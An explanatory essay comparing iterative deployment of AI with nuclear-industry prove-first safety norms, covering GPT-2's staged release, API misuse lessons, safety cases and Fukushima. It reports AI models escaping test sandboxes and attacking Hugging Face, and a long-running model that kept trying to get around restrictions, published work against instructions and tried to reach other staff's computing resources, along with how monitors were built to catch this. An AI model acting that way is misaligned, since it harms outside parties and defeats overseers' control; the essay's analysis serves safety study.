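# Iterative deployment of AI compared with nuclear and high-reliability safety norms

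## Safety proved in advance and safety learned in use

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing artificial intelligence (AI) systems in successive steps of capability or access, and using what people observe at each step to make the next one safer. OpenAI, its best-known defender, argues that developers and society learn about the risks through experience with each system before a stronger one arrives. Nuclear power and several other hazardous industries instead follow the prove-first norm, under which an operator must show that a system is acceptably safe before it may run.

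Engineers check that a road bridge is safe before it opens. They may park rows of loaded lorries on it and measure how far the deck sags, and if it sags more than they calculated, the bridge stays shut until they know why. The maker of a phone app also tests it before release, but then uses crash reports to find remaining faults and sends out patches, often within days. This approach suits apps because a crash usually wastes only a few minutes of the user's time, and the maker could never have tested all the ways in which millions of people would use the app. It would not suit bridges, because a collapse can kill people and no later repair can undo that. AI models resemble apps in that they are software, and a company that runs one on its own computers can change it overnight. But some of the harms that people fear from the most capable models would be as hard to reverse as a bridge collapse.

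### Terms from safety engineering

The 2022 glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a hazard as the potential for harm, or a condition that might work against safety. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In its simplest mathematical form, risk is an average, R = Σ pᵢCᵢ, found by multiplying each possible scenario's probability p by the size of its consequence C and adding the results. Suppose one fault has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $1 million of damage, and another has a 1 in a million chance of causing $10 billion. Each adds $10,000 a year to the sum. Operators of a few hundred similar plants would meet the first fault several times a year and could learn from it, but they could not learn about the second by waiting for it to happen. The IAEA calls it controversial to add together scenarios whose consequences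 differ so widely. It also notes that in security matters, where the outcome depends more on human decisions than on random failures, analysts can seldom put a number on the likelihood. Deliberate misuse of AI is hard to quantify for the same reason.

A safety case is the document or documents in which an operator argues that a system is safe enough. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives the British Ministry of Defence's standard, which requires a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a model that answers questions in a chat window would therefore not cover the same model working unattended with access to a company's servers.

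Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident. The IAEA describes five levels for a nuclear plant. Operators first try to prevent abnormal operation, then to detect and control it, then to keep an accident from damaging the reactor core, then to limit a severe accident, and finally to reduce the harm from any radioactive release. Independence is the hardest part to achieve, because even five layers can fail together if they all rely on the same power supply.

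When some layers of defence fail and others hold, the event or condition is called a precursor if it could have led to a serious accident had the remaining layers failed too. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had gone wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* counts a period of degraded equipment as a precursor if it raised that probability by at least one in a million. The threshold for a "significant" precursor is one in a thousand. This scoring provides evidence about safety from events that did little harm, but it depends on a model of how the plant fails.

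A high-reliability organization runs a hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. The idea comes from Berkeley researchers who studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in the mid-1980s. *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a history by Roberts, one of those researchers, repeats six criteria that her colleague Gene Rochlin drew up in 1993. The criterion that bears directly on iterative deployment is that such an organization is reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error, "for fear that the first error will be the last trial".

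Roberts acknowledges weaknesses in the concept. Scholars still do not agree on a definition, and most studies choose organizations the researchers already believe are reliable, which makes it hard to tell which habits produce the reliability and which merely accompany it. She also points out that all three organizations took many years to become as good as the researchers found them. In the 1930s, American air traffic controllers tracked aircraft with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, and had no direct radio link to the pilots. A low accident rate today may therefore rest on decades of sometimes painful operating experience.

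Resilience is the ability to notice, absorb and recover from failures that nobody foresaw. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted it with anticipation, the attempt to prevent harm before it occurs. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety*, anticipation requires knowing what will go wrong, how probable it is, and which remedy will work without making matters worse. Resilience requires resources that people can use for many purposes, such as money, skill and communications, because they do not know in advance which problem they will have to solve. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, though he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. This exception matters for AI because the argument over the strongest models is largely about whether it applies to them.

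Drift occurs when everyday practice gradually moves away from its safety margins through steps that each seem reasonable. A maintenance team under pressure to save money might lengthen the interval between inspections by a month. If nothing breaks, the new interval becomes normal, and a proposal the next year to add another month is compared with that interval rather than the original one. This can happen without anyone being reckless, and the people involved often do not notice it.

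### How an AI model reaches its users

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, usually goes through several stages before the public can use it. In training, the developer's computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on its training tasks. Internal evaluation follows training and often overlaps with it. Testers measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems, and how it behaves under pressure. The developer can then widen access gradually.

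| Stage | Who uses the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody yet; the model practises on set tasks | Stop the run or change the tasks |
| Internal evaluation | Testers, on the staff or from outside | Hold the model back or add safeguards |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and software | Restrict its uses or withdraw it |
| Trusted users | Selected outside people and organizations | Monitor use and cut off access |
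| Public service | Anyone with an account | Monitor use, add filters, or return to an earlier model |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Publish a new version; old copies remain in use |

Not every model goes through all six stages, or in this order. Many never become open-weight models, whose weights (parameters) the developer publishes for download. This is the only step the developer cannot reverse. Before then, a company can attempt a rollback, which means replacing the running model with an earlier version or withdrawing access, but this does not undo harm the model has already caused.

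Writers on AI use "deployment" for almost any stage after training. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organization that developed it. They also examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. A few of the texts explicitly include internal use. A company's promise to finish its safety tests "before deployment" is therefore hard to assess until the company says which deployment it means.

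The ambiguity matters in practice because developers use their most capable models internally first. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. New rules in California, New York and the European Union require some periodic reports from developers, and the paper proposes that the reports' coverage of internal use include capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. But a customer or journalist who watches only public releases will see each model after it has already done a good deal of work.

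A model can affect the world even before it is deployed internally. Developers now train and test many models as agents, which run commands and use software on their own, and try to confine them to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when they escaped through the infrastructure around the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, in both training and evaluation.

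The comparison with the bridge is weaker here, because a bridge stays in place during a load test and engineers can clear the area beneath it. A test meant to prove that a capable AI agent is safe can itself harm people who never agreed to take part. A norm requiring proof of safety only before public release would not have applied to the July incident, and neither would a policy of releasing models to the public in small steps.

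### Two ends of a range

In practice, the two rules are the ends of a range. The IAEA divides the life of a nuclear facility into siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. During commissioning, the operator brings the finished systems into working order and verifies that they match the design, which can include tests with nuclear material. Some of the evidence for a reactor's safety therefore comes from running parts of it, under restrictions, before ordinary operation begins. The safety case for a radioactive waste repository may relate to a single stage of development, in which case it should list the open questions and guide the work needed to settle them.

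The burden of proof varies among nuclear facilities. Under what the IAEA calls a graded approach, controls become stricter as the likelihood and possible consequences of losing control grow. AI developers evaluate models before releasing them, and sometimes hold them back.

A commissioning test still differs from an AI evaluation in that the engineers have calculated what the plant should do, and they compare its behaviour with the calculation. AI developers can forecast some broad trends in performance, but they have no design from which to calculate what a model should do, so they discover much of what it can do by trying it. A good result in an AI evaluation therefore shows how the model behaved in the cases the testers thought of, but there is less theory to justify extending the conclusion to other cases.

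Staged release also relies on the assumption that a small step brings at most a small surprise. Nuclear engineers call the exception a cliff edge effect, which the IAEA defines as an abrupt change to severely abnormal conditions after a small deviation in some parameter. In AI, the worry is that a modest gain in skill, or access to one more tool, could turn a model that usually fails at a dangerous task into one that usually succeeds. If so, using the earlier model without incident would give little warning about the later one.

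People who disagree about iterative deployment therefore usually agree on proceeding in steps, but differ on what a developer must know before each one. The prove-first norm requires the operator to make a positive case that the next step is safe. A looser rule requires only that nobody has found an unacceptable danger and that the developer expects to be able to correct mistakes. They also disagree about who decides. A reactor operator needs a licence from a regulator, while AI companies have mostly decided for themselves. Finally, they disagree about whether work should stop after a surprise, for how long, and who has to be satisfied before it starts again.

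### Learning or drift

Staged release can produce a series of steps, each a little bolder than the last, with no catastrophe so far, whether developers are learning or drifting, so the record of releases alone cannot show which is happening. When developers are learning, what they observe at one step changes the next. They notice a surprise, work out its cause, warn whoever needs to know, repair the safeguard, check that the repair works, and hold back or withdraw the system if it does not. When they are drifting, they treat the lack of a disaster as permission for the next step. Tests get shorter, exceptions become routine, and staff come to expect events that would once have stopped work.

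In September 2026, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a sandbox, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The security upgrades it had made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient, and it began improving its test security again. The pause looks like learning, since OpenAI detected the failure, disclosed it and gave up training time to address it. But the second escape means that the company had resumed training after the first pause with inadequate fixes. Whether this counts as learning from use depends on what OpenAI checked before it first resumed training, and on whether the second set of fixes had to pass a harder test than the first.

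## How iterative deployment is meant to work

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs of text. In February the company announced a version with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a much smaller one, because it feared that people would use the large model to write fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the decision as an experiment and says OpenAI was not sure it was right. A May update to the post said the stages were meant to give people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society, and evaluate the effects of each stage before the next.

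The other three sizes came out in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the intervals. It formed partnerships with four outside research groups, monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and used its findings about the smaller models to guide how it handled the larger ones.

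One of those findings came from Cornell University, where researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The model with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72, and the largest scored 6.91. When OpenAI published the largest model in November, it wrote that the small gain over the 774-million model had made it more inclined to release it. In iterative deployment, a developer typically measures a worrying property in the model that is already out, and releases the next model if it adds little to that property. This works only if the developer has picked the right property. A spammer may care less about how credible each message is than about how many usable messages the model can write without a person checking them.

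Solaiman and colleagues searched for misuse of GPT-2 and found people discussing spam and phishing, but nobody who had written code for either. They acknowledged that their search was limited. They could follow amateurs and moderately skilled programmers on public forums, but well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers are hard to observe, and OpenAI could not devote significant resources to them. Those groups were also the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, so the lack of evidence of misuse was least informative about the most dangerous users.

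GPT-2 also differed from most later cases because OpenAI published the model's weights at each stage and could not take them back. OpenAI could not delay the next size for long either, since students elsewhere were already reproducing the model, and one group published its version. The nine months provided time to study the smaller models before the larger ones were available.

### Lessons from paying customers

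In June 2020 OpenAI began offering its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside developers send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. The company could now review what customers were building, limit how fast they used the model, and cut off their access. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives the results of the first two years.

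OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading material under false identities. It stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be.

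OpenAI capped the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce because earlier influence operations had relied on long articles written by hand. It then ran a pilot with longer outputs and found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke its rules. The company came to suspect that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk. This is good evidence for learning from use, because OpenAI tested a safeguard that seemed reasonable and changed its mind based on the results.

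OpenAI also found that existing academic tests were a poor guide to the problems it met in practice. Some measured only a narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and some used multiple-choice questions although customers were asking the model to write freely. OpenAI therefore built its own measures and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and used them to filter the training data for later models.

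The count of hundreds covers only the people OpenAI caught. The company implicitly acknowledged this in the same post by asking what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect. It also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy, and that its internal studies of the models' wider social impact had often raised more questions than they answered. OpenAI therefore learned a good deal in the first two years about individual customers breaking its rules, but much less about the technology's effects on society.

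In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI generalized from this experience. It argued that it could not predict in a laboratory all the ways people would use or abuse its models, and so had to release them gradually "to a steadily broadening group of people". Gradual release was meant to supplement testing. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it and before releasing it publicly, and said that later systems might need longer.

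### Three claims

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) combines three reasons for iterative deployment in one sentence: developers learn about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people receive the benefits of AI. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the three sometimes support different decisions.

Developers need some users and good monitoring to learn from a deployment. A few hundred employees may be enough to expose a fault in how a model follows instructions, but they would probably not have thought of using it to advertise dubious medicines. Society can adapt only if people outside the company know what the model can do and have time to act on that knowledge before a stronger model arrives. A company that uses a model internally for six months learns from it, but schools, banks and governments learn nothing unless the company tells them.

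The claim about benefits supports releasing models widely and soon. It conflicts with the claim about adaptation when a company decides how long to wait between models, because a shorter wait brings the benefits sooner but leaves everyone else less time to prepare. Evidence that people find a model useful is a reason to release it, but does not show whether releasing it made the next one safer.

OpenAI has placed limits on the argument about adaptation. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it expected society to "co-evolve" with AI, but it also considered a future in which superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, develops too fast for society to adapt in the usual way. It wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. OpenAI therefore accepts something close to the prove-first norm, at least for superintelligence.

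### The loop, step by step

Iterative deployment is a cycle that begins with a limited release. The developer gives a model to a small group, assuming that the first failures will be tolerable and that the group will stay small. The second assumption proved wrong for Stability AI, which in 2022 offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service ahead of a planned release of the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

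The developer then monitors what users and the model do. This assumes that harmful behaviour leaves traces where the developer looks, which was doubtful for state-sponsored users of GPT-2. Monitoring a model on the company's own servers is much easier than searching public forums for signs of how people are using downloaded weights. Even so, the developer may not be able to tell from a log of requests what a customer did with the answers.

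People discover a problem by recognising an odd event as a warning and working out its cause. Staff have to be willing to report the event, and they need enough time to investigate before the next release. A clear policy also helps, as OpenAI's slow response to some misuse of GPT-3 showed.

Next, the developer turns the failure into an evaluation, a test that it can repeat on later models. This assumes that the incident represents a wider class of failures. If a model deletes a customer's files after misreading an instruction, a test that repeats the same instruction may show only that the developer has fixed how the model handles that wording. A better test would vary the wording, the files and the task.

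The developer also builds a safeguard, such as further training, a filter or a restriction on what the model can access. It has to assume that the safeguard addresses the cause of the failure. The cap on GPT-3's output shows why someone needs to check that assumption.

Finally, the developer widens access, assuming that good results with few users will hold with many. But a small pilot can miss rare failures. Suppose one conversation in a million goes seriously wrong. A pilot with 10,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of having no such failure, while a public service with 10 million conversations a day would have about ten a day. The developer therefore needs to keep monitoring after the wider release and be prepared to reverse it.

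OpenAI now applies different safeguards as access to a model widens. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and protects against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access. The loop can therefore run several times before the public sees a model.

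### Does the next model resemble the last?

Even if every step works, it makes only the current model safer, so iterative deployment also depends on the lessons applying to the next model. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI defended this assumption by contrasting two ways AI might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of what people can do. In a "discontinuous world", AGI arrives in a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing ones, so developers can use weaker systems only to rehearse for it. In a "continuous world", the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make each system safe by learning from the one before. OpenAI wrote that it had come to hold the continuous view, under which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

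Steady gains in a model's scores do not rule out a cliff edge in its behaviour or in the harm it can do. Cornell's credibility scores are evidence of smooth change in one property, within one family of models that differed mainly in size. We can infer little from them about a model trained in a new way or connected to new tools.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He also said that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones.

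The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but thinks OpenAI relies far too much on continuity. He lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the releases that may already have been jumps. He worries most that a future model could become much more dangerous just as the usual safety methods stop working on it, since greater capability may cause both. He concludes that iterative deployment can be valuable only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

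OpenAI's position is more cautious than its phrase about a continuous world suggests. In the same statement, it called lessons from earlier models and training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also said that it might restrict some later models to trusted users or secure settings, or release tools that an AI had developed but withhold the AI itself. It did not say how much a new model would have to differ from the last before the old lessons no longer applied.

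### The argument over GPT-2

The 2025 statement used GPT-2 as its example of the discontinuous view. OpenAI wrote that it had initially withheld the model because it was treating the systems of the time with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company and a co-author of its 2019 report, objected on X within days. He wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He added that none of the caution had rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly.

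The documents from 2019 support him. OpenAI's published reasons were about spam, fake news and impersonation, and the purposes it gave for staged release are close to two of its three claims in 2025. Published documents cannot rule out that some staff privately thought of GPT-2 as practice for a sudden AGI, but the company did not need that belief to justify what it did.

In remarks quoted in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage also granted that releasing the full model at once would probably have been fine, but denied that this made it responsible given the information at the time. Iterative deployment needs this distinction between what a developer knew and how the release turned out. A developer that judges its past caution only by the outcome is likely to become less cautious, because every release without incident will make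 the caution look excessive.

His most serious charge was that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and would otherwise keep releasing. He called this very dangerous for advanced AI. Other parts of the statement suggest the opposite, including a passage saying that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Brundage was predicting where the argument would lead. The text alone cannot show whether he was right, and OpenAI's later decisions about when to stop are better evidence.

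OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but it seems to have changed the disputed sentence. The version that thezvi quotes describes a level of caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, which is the word Brundage had challenged. The revised sentence uses "outsized", which is slightly milder, but it still presents GPT-2 as a product of the discontinuous view.

### A long-running model in 2026

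OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full cycle of iterative deployment, all of it inside the company. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and it monitored their use. The model then behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. When it met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it. Some of its actions seemed acceptable individually, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence. In one case, it published work outside the company against its instructions, and other people used that work before OpenAI took it down.

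OpenAI paused internal access, turned the incidents into new evaluations, and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks, which earlier training had not taught it to do well. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. To test the monitor, staff recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention.

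The case supports the claim that developers learn from use. OpenAI's tests had missed the failures, but a few weeks or months of restricted work exposed them. The company then stopped the work and changed both the model and the tests. The harm was small because access was limited. A public launch could have revealed the same faults while putting many more people at risk.

It is weaker evidence that the loop left the model safe enough. OpenAI did not publish the number of replays, the proportion of unwanted actions that the monitor caught, or how often it interrupted harmless work. The company noted that the model might not repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay, because of randomness and because staff could not recreate each situation perfectly. The replays also tested failures that OpenAI already knew about, whereas the original problem was that nobody had anticipated those failures. The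 weeks after access resumed appeared quiet according to the same monitoring, which would not have counted any circumvention it missed.

Rating severity is another difficulty. The misses that OpenAI rated as low included an unsuccessful attempt to enter computing resources belonging to other employees, and a command that timed out before it could try to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on one machine. Neither did much damage. An analyst counting precursors the way the NRC does would also ask what would have happened if the attempt had succeeded or the command had run. The consequences might still have been minor, but the analyst could not conclude that from the lack of actual damage.

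OpenAI wrote the new tests, ran them, graded the results and decided that staff could use the model again. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, also keeps release decisions inside the company. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. An outside examiner could have chosen replays that OpenAI had not used when it designed the monitor, and set the pass mark before seeing the results. After the restart, OpenAI kept adjusting the safeguards to reduce needless interruptions. That is sensible, since people start to ignore an alarm that goes off constantly, but such adjustments can shrink the safety margin unless somebody repeats the tests after each one.

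The episode also counts against a strong version of the continuity assumption. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. A developer relying on that record would have expected the new model to stop too, and would have had little warning that it would keep trying for an hour. The restricted setting and the company's readiness to pause protected OpenAI.

A lesson can also fail to reach other parts of the same company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the Hugging Face attack, disclosed that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, extended the monitoring, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence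 of alignment. The wider monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

OpenAI went further in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for successful results. OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. It treats that as a long-term aim, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The same difficulty affects iterative deployment, since developers cannot learn from the current model about behaviour that first appears in the next one.

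## How nuclear regulation demands proof before operation

### Trials on paper

American engineers settled on proving reactors safe in advance before anyone had built one to generate electricity. In June 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled the country's nuclear technology, set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee chaired by the physicist Edward Teller. In *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962), written with Allen Brown, Teller explained why reactor designers could not use trial and error as the rest of American industry did. An error in making a car might kill up to ten people, and one in an aeroplane's safety devices might kill 150, but a reactor that released its radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city. He wrote that "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic". Jack Devanney, who quotes the passage to attack it, gives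 the page as 104.

Teller was looking back 15 years, but he had made a similar case in public by 1955. *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper he wrote with McCullough and Mills for that year's Atoms for Peace conference in Geneva, gave two physical reasons for caution. The first was speed. In a runaway reactor, power multiplies by about 2.7 in each interval τ = ℓ/k, where ℓ is the average time between generations of neutrons. The excess reactivity k is the fraction by which each generation outnumbers the last, once the reaction no longer depends on slower, delayed neutrons. For a large reactor, the paper took ℓ as 0.001 seconds and k as 0.01, which makes τ 0.1 seconds. Power then rises about a thousandfold in 0.7 seconds. No operator could respond in time, so the automatic shutdown system would have to work the first time it was needed.

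The other reason was the radioactive material inside. They thought it very misleading to compare a runaway reactor with an atomic bomb, because the explosion would be small. But a reactor producing 60 megawatts of electricity, small by today's standards, would build up about 100 kilograms of fission products in a year. By their calculation, that could contaminate, up to the tolerable limit, a layer of air one kilometre deep and 1,000 kilometres on each side.

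McCullough and colleagues called absolute safety impossible and wanted designers to reduce the hazards until what remained was an "acceptable calculated risk". They also distinguished a reactor's staff, who accept the danger knowingly, from its neighbours, who do not. They wanted operators to be as careful after ten years of safe running as on the first day.

### Licensing an American reactor

A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States first writes a safety analysis report for the NRC. The report describes the site and the design, and includes calculations of how the plant would respond to a list of design-basis accidents. These are accidents that a plant must be able to withstand without harm to people or the environment, as Guerra and Khlaaf explain in a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. One is a complete break of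 the largest cooling pipe. For most existing reactors, the applicant must show that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

The applicant must also meet the single-failure criterion, which means assuming that one safety component fails in addition to the accident. If one pump is enough to cool the core, the plant needs at least two. The rule is clear to designers and guards against ordinary breakdowns, but it offers little protection against a single event that disables both pumps.

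NRC staff then check the report, question the applicant and run some calculations of their own. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which grew out of Teller's committee, gives a separate opinion. Members of the public who would be affected can contest the application at a hearing.

Under the older procedure, the NRC grants a construction permit based on a preliminary design, and an operating licence after the applicant submits the final design. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation but lists inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. The NRC must confirm that the plant meets all the criteria before anyone loads fuel. Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received its combined licence in February 2012 and permission to load fuel in August 2022, although construction problems caused most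 of the delay.

After loading the fuel, operators start the chain reaction and run tests at up to about 5% of full power. They then raise the power in stages, commonly pausing near 25%, 50% and 75% to compare temperatures, flows and neutron levels with predictions. The Vogtle 3 reactor first sustained a chain reaction in March 2023 and entered commercial service that July. This staged testing is the part of nuclear practice most like iterative deployment, but it begins only after the regulator has accepted the argument for running at full power.

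The licence also sets in advance the conditions under which operators must stop. If one emergency generator breaks, for example, they traditionally have 72 hours to repair it before they must start shutting the reactor down. The plant manager does not have to decide under financial pressure whether the remaining generator is good enough. OpenAI had no comparable outside rule when it decided to let staff resume using its long-running model.

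### The British safety case

British regulators prescribe less of the design. The operator writes a safety case, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation examines. The regulator can withhold consent at stages such as construction, fuel loading and first operation. Even after meeting the basic safety limits, the operator must reduce risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the courts explained what "reasonably practicable" means. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a new valve costs £2 million and would prevent harm valued at £1 million. The valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to fit it. If the valve cost £50 million, the operator could probably refuse. The law sets no exact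 ratio, so the threshold is open to argument.

The British approach suits unfamiliar designs because the operator has to work out what could go wrong instead of following rules written for a different design. It also relies heavily on the regulator's ability to find flaws in the operator's argument. Operators have to keep the safety case current, and they carry out a major review of it every ten years.

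### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Design-basis analysis shows whether a plant survives particular accidents, but it doesn't estimate how likely a worse one is. To estimate that likelihood, analysts use probabilistic risk assessment. They take an initiating event, estimate how often it occurs, and multiply that frequency by the chance that each successive barrier fails. The figures in this simplified event tree are invented.

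| Event | Frequency or chance of failure | Frequency of the sequence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 0.05 a year | Once in 20 years |
| Both emergency generators fail | 0.01 | Once in 2,000 years |
| The steam-driven cooling pump fails | 0.05 | Once in 40,000 years |
| Staff fail to restore power in time, and the core is damaged | 0.2 | Once in 200,000 years |
| The containment building fails early | 0.1 | Once in 2 million years |

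The core-damage frequency for this sequence is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 5 in a million per year. A real assessment adds up thousands of sequences. Each probability has to account for the failures before it. For example, the 0.01 for the generators might come from two machines that each fail one time in ten, but multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 is correct only if nothing makes them fail together.

The NRC's benchmarks are one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release per 100,000. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, and a large early release is one that could kill people nearby before they have time to leave. The invented sequence would account for 5% of each benchmark. The NRC uses the benchmarks to guide its decisions, but they are not legal limits, and a plant that meets them must still follow the other rules.

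The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, it relied on uncertain data about equipment and overlooked causes of accidents such as earthquakes and ageing, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979. But the study had drawn attention to small leaks of cooling water, which earlier analysts had neglected in favour of huge pipe breaks. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, causing such a leak, and about half the core melted.

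### The calculations against the record

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents in that time severely damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three cores melted. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged core per 4,000.

At the American benchmark of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect two in 20,000 reactor-years, with about a 32% chance of three or more. The record is therefore compatible with the benchmark, but much harder to reconcile with the lower figures many plants have calculated for themselves. If the worldwide average had been one in 50,000, the chance of three or more accidents would have been below 1%.

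This comparison is crude. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that lacked a Western-style containment building, and plants elsewhere made many improvements after each accident. The count also leaves out smaller meltdowns, such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966. The average over such different reactors is still a good reason to doubt that the calculations include everything that matters, though it cannot show whether the calculation for one modern plant is right.

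### Fukushima

The designers of Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s planned for a tsunami about 3 metres high, based on waves that had reached the area from Chile in 1960. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised the estimate to nearly 6 metres. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, so they appeared to have a comfortable margin. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the grid, and the emergency generators started as intended. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. It disabled much of the switchgear and the generators that supplied the three operating reactors, whose cores melted over the following days.

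Suppose that in the invented event tree, a flood once in 1,000 years cuts off the grid and disables both generators and the pump. Even if staff restore power four times out of five, floods alone would cause core damage once in 5,000 years. That is 40 times the frequency in the table and twice the American benchmark for all causes combined. The analyst's original arithmetic would be correct, but it would have omitted the largest source of risk.

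In 2008, TEPCO engineers used an official earthquake assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Managers asked a professional society to study the method further and did not build a higher wall. The company gave the regulator that figure four days before the 2011 tsunami. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a Japanese parliamentary inquiry in 2012 blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO.

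The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer than Fukushima to the earthquake's centre and faced a wave of about 13 metres, but its reactors shut down safely. Its builders had chosen a site nearly 15 metres above the sea, partly because they took old records of tsunamis on that coast seriously. Fukushima is evidence that proof in advance can fail when people underestimate a hazard and fail to revise the estimate when new evidence arrives. Onagawa suggests that the people responsible for Fukushima could have done better before an accident happened.

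### Was the harm ever intolerable?

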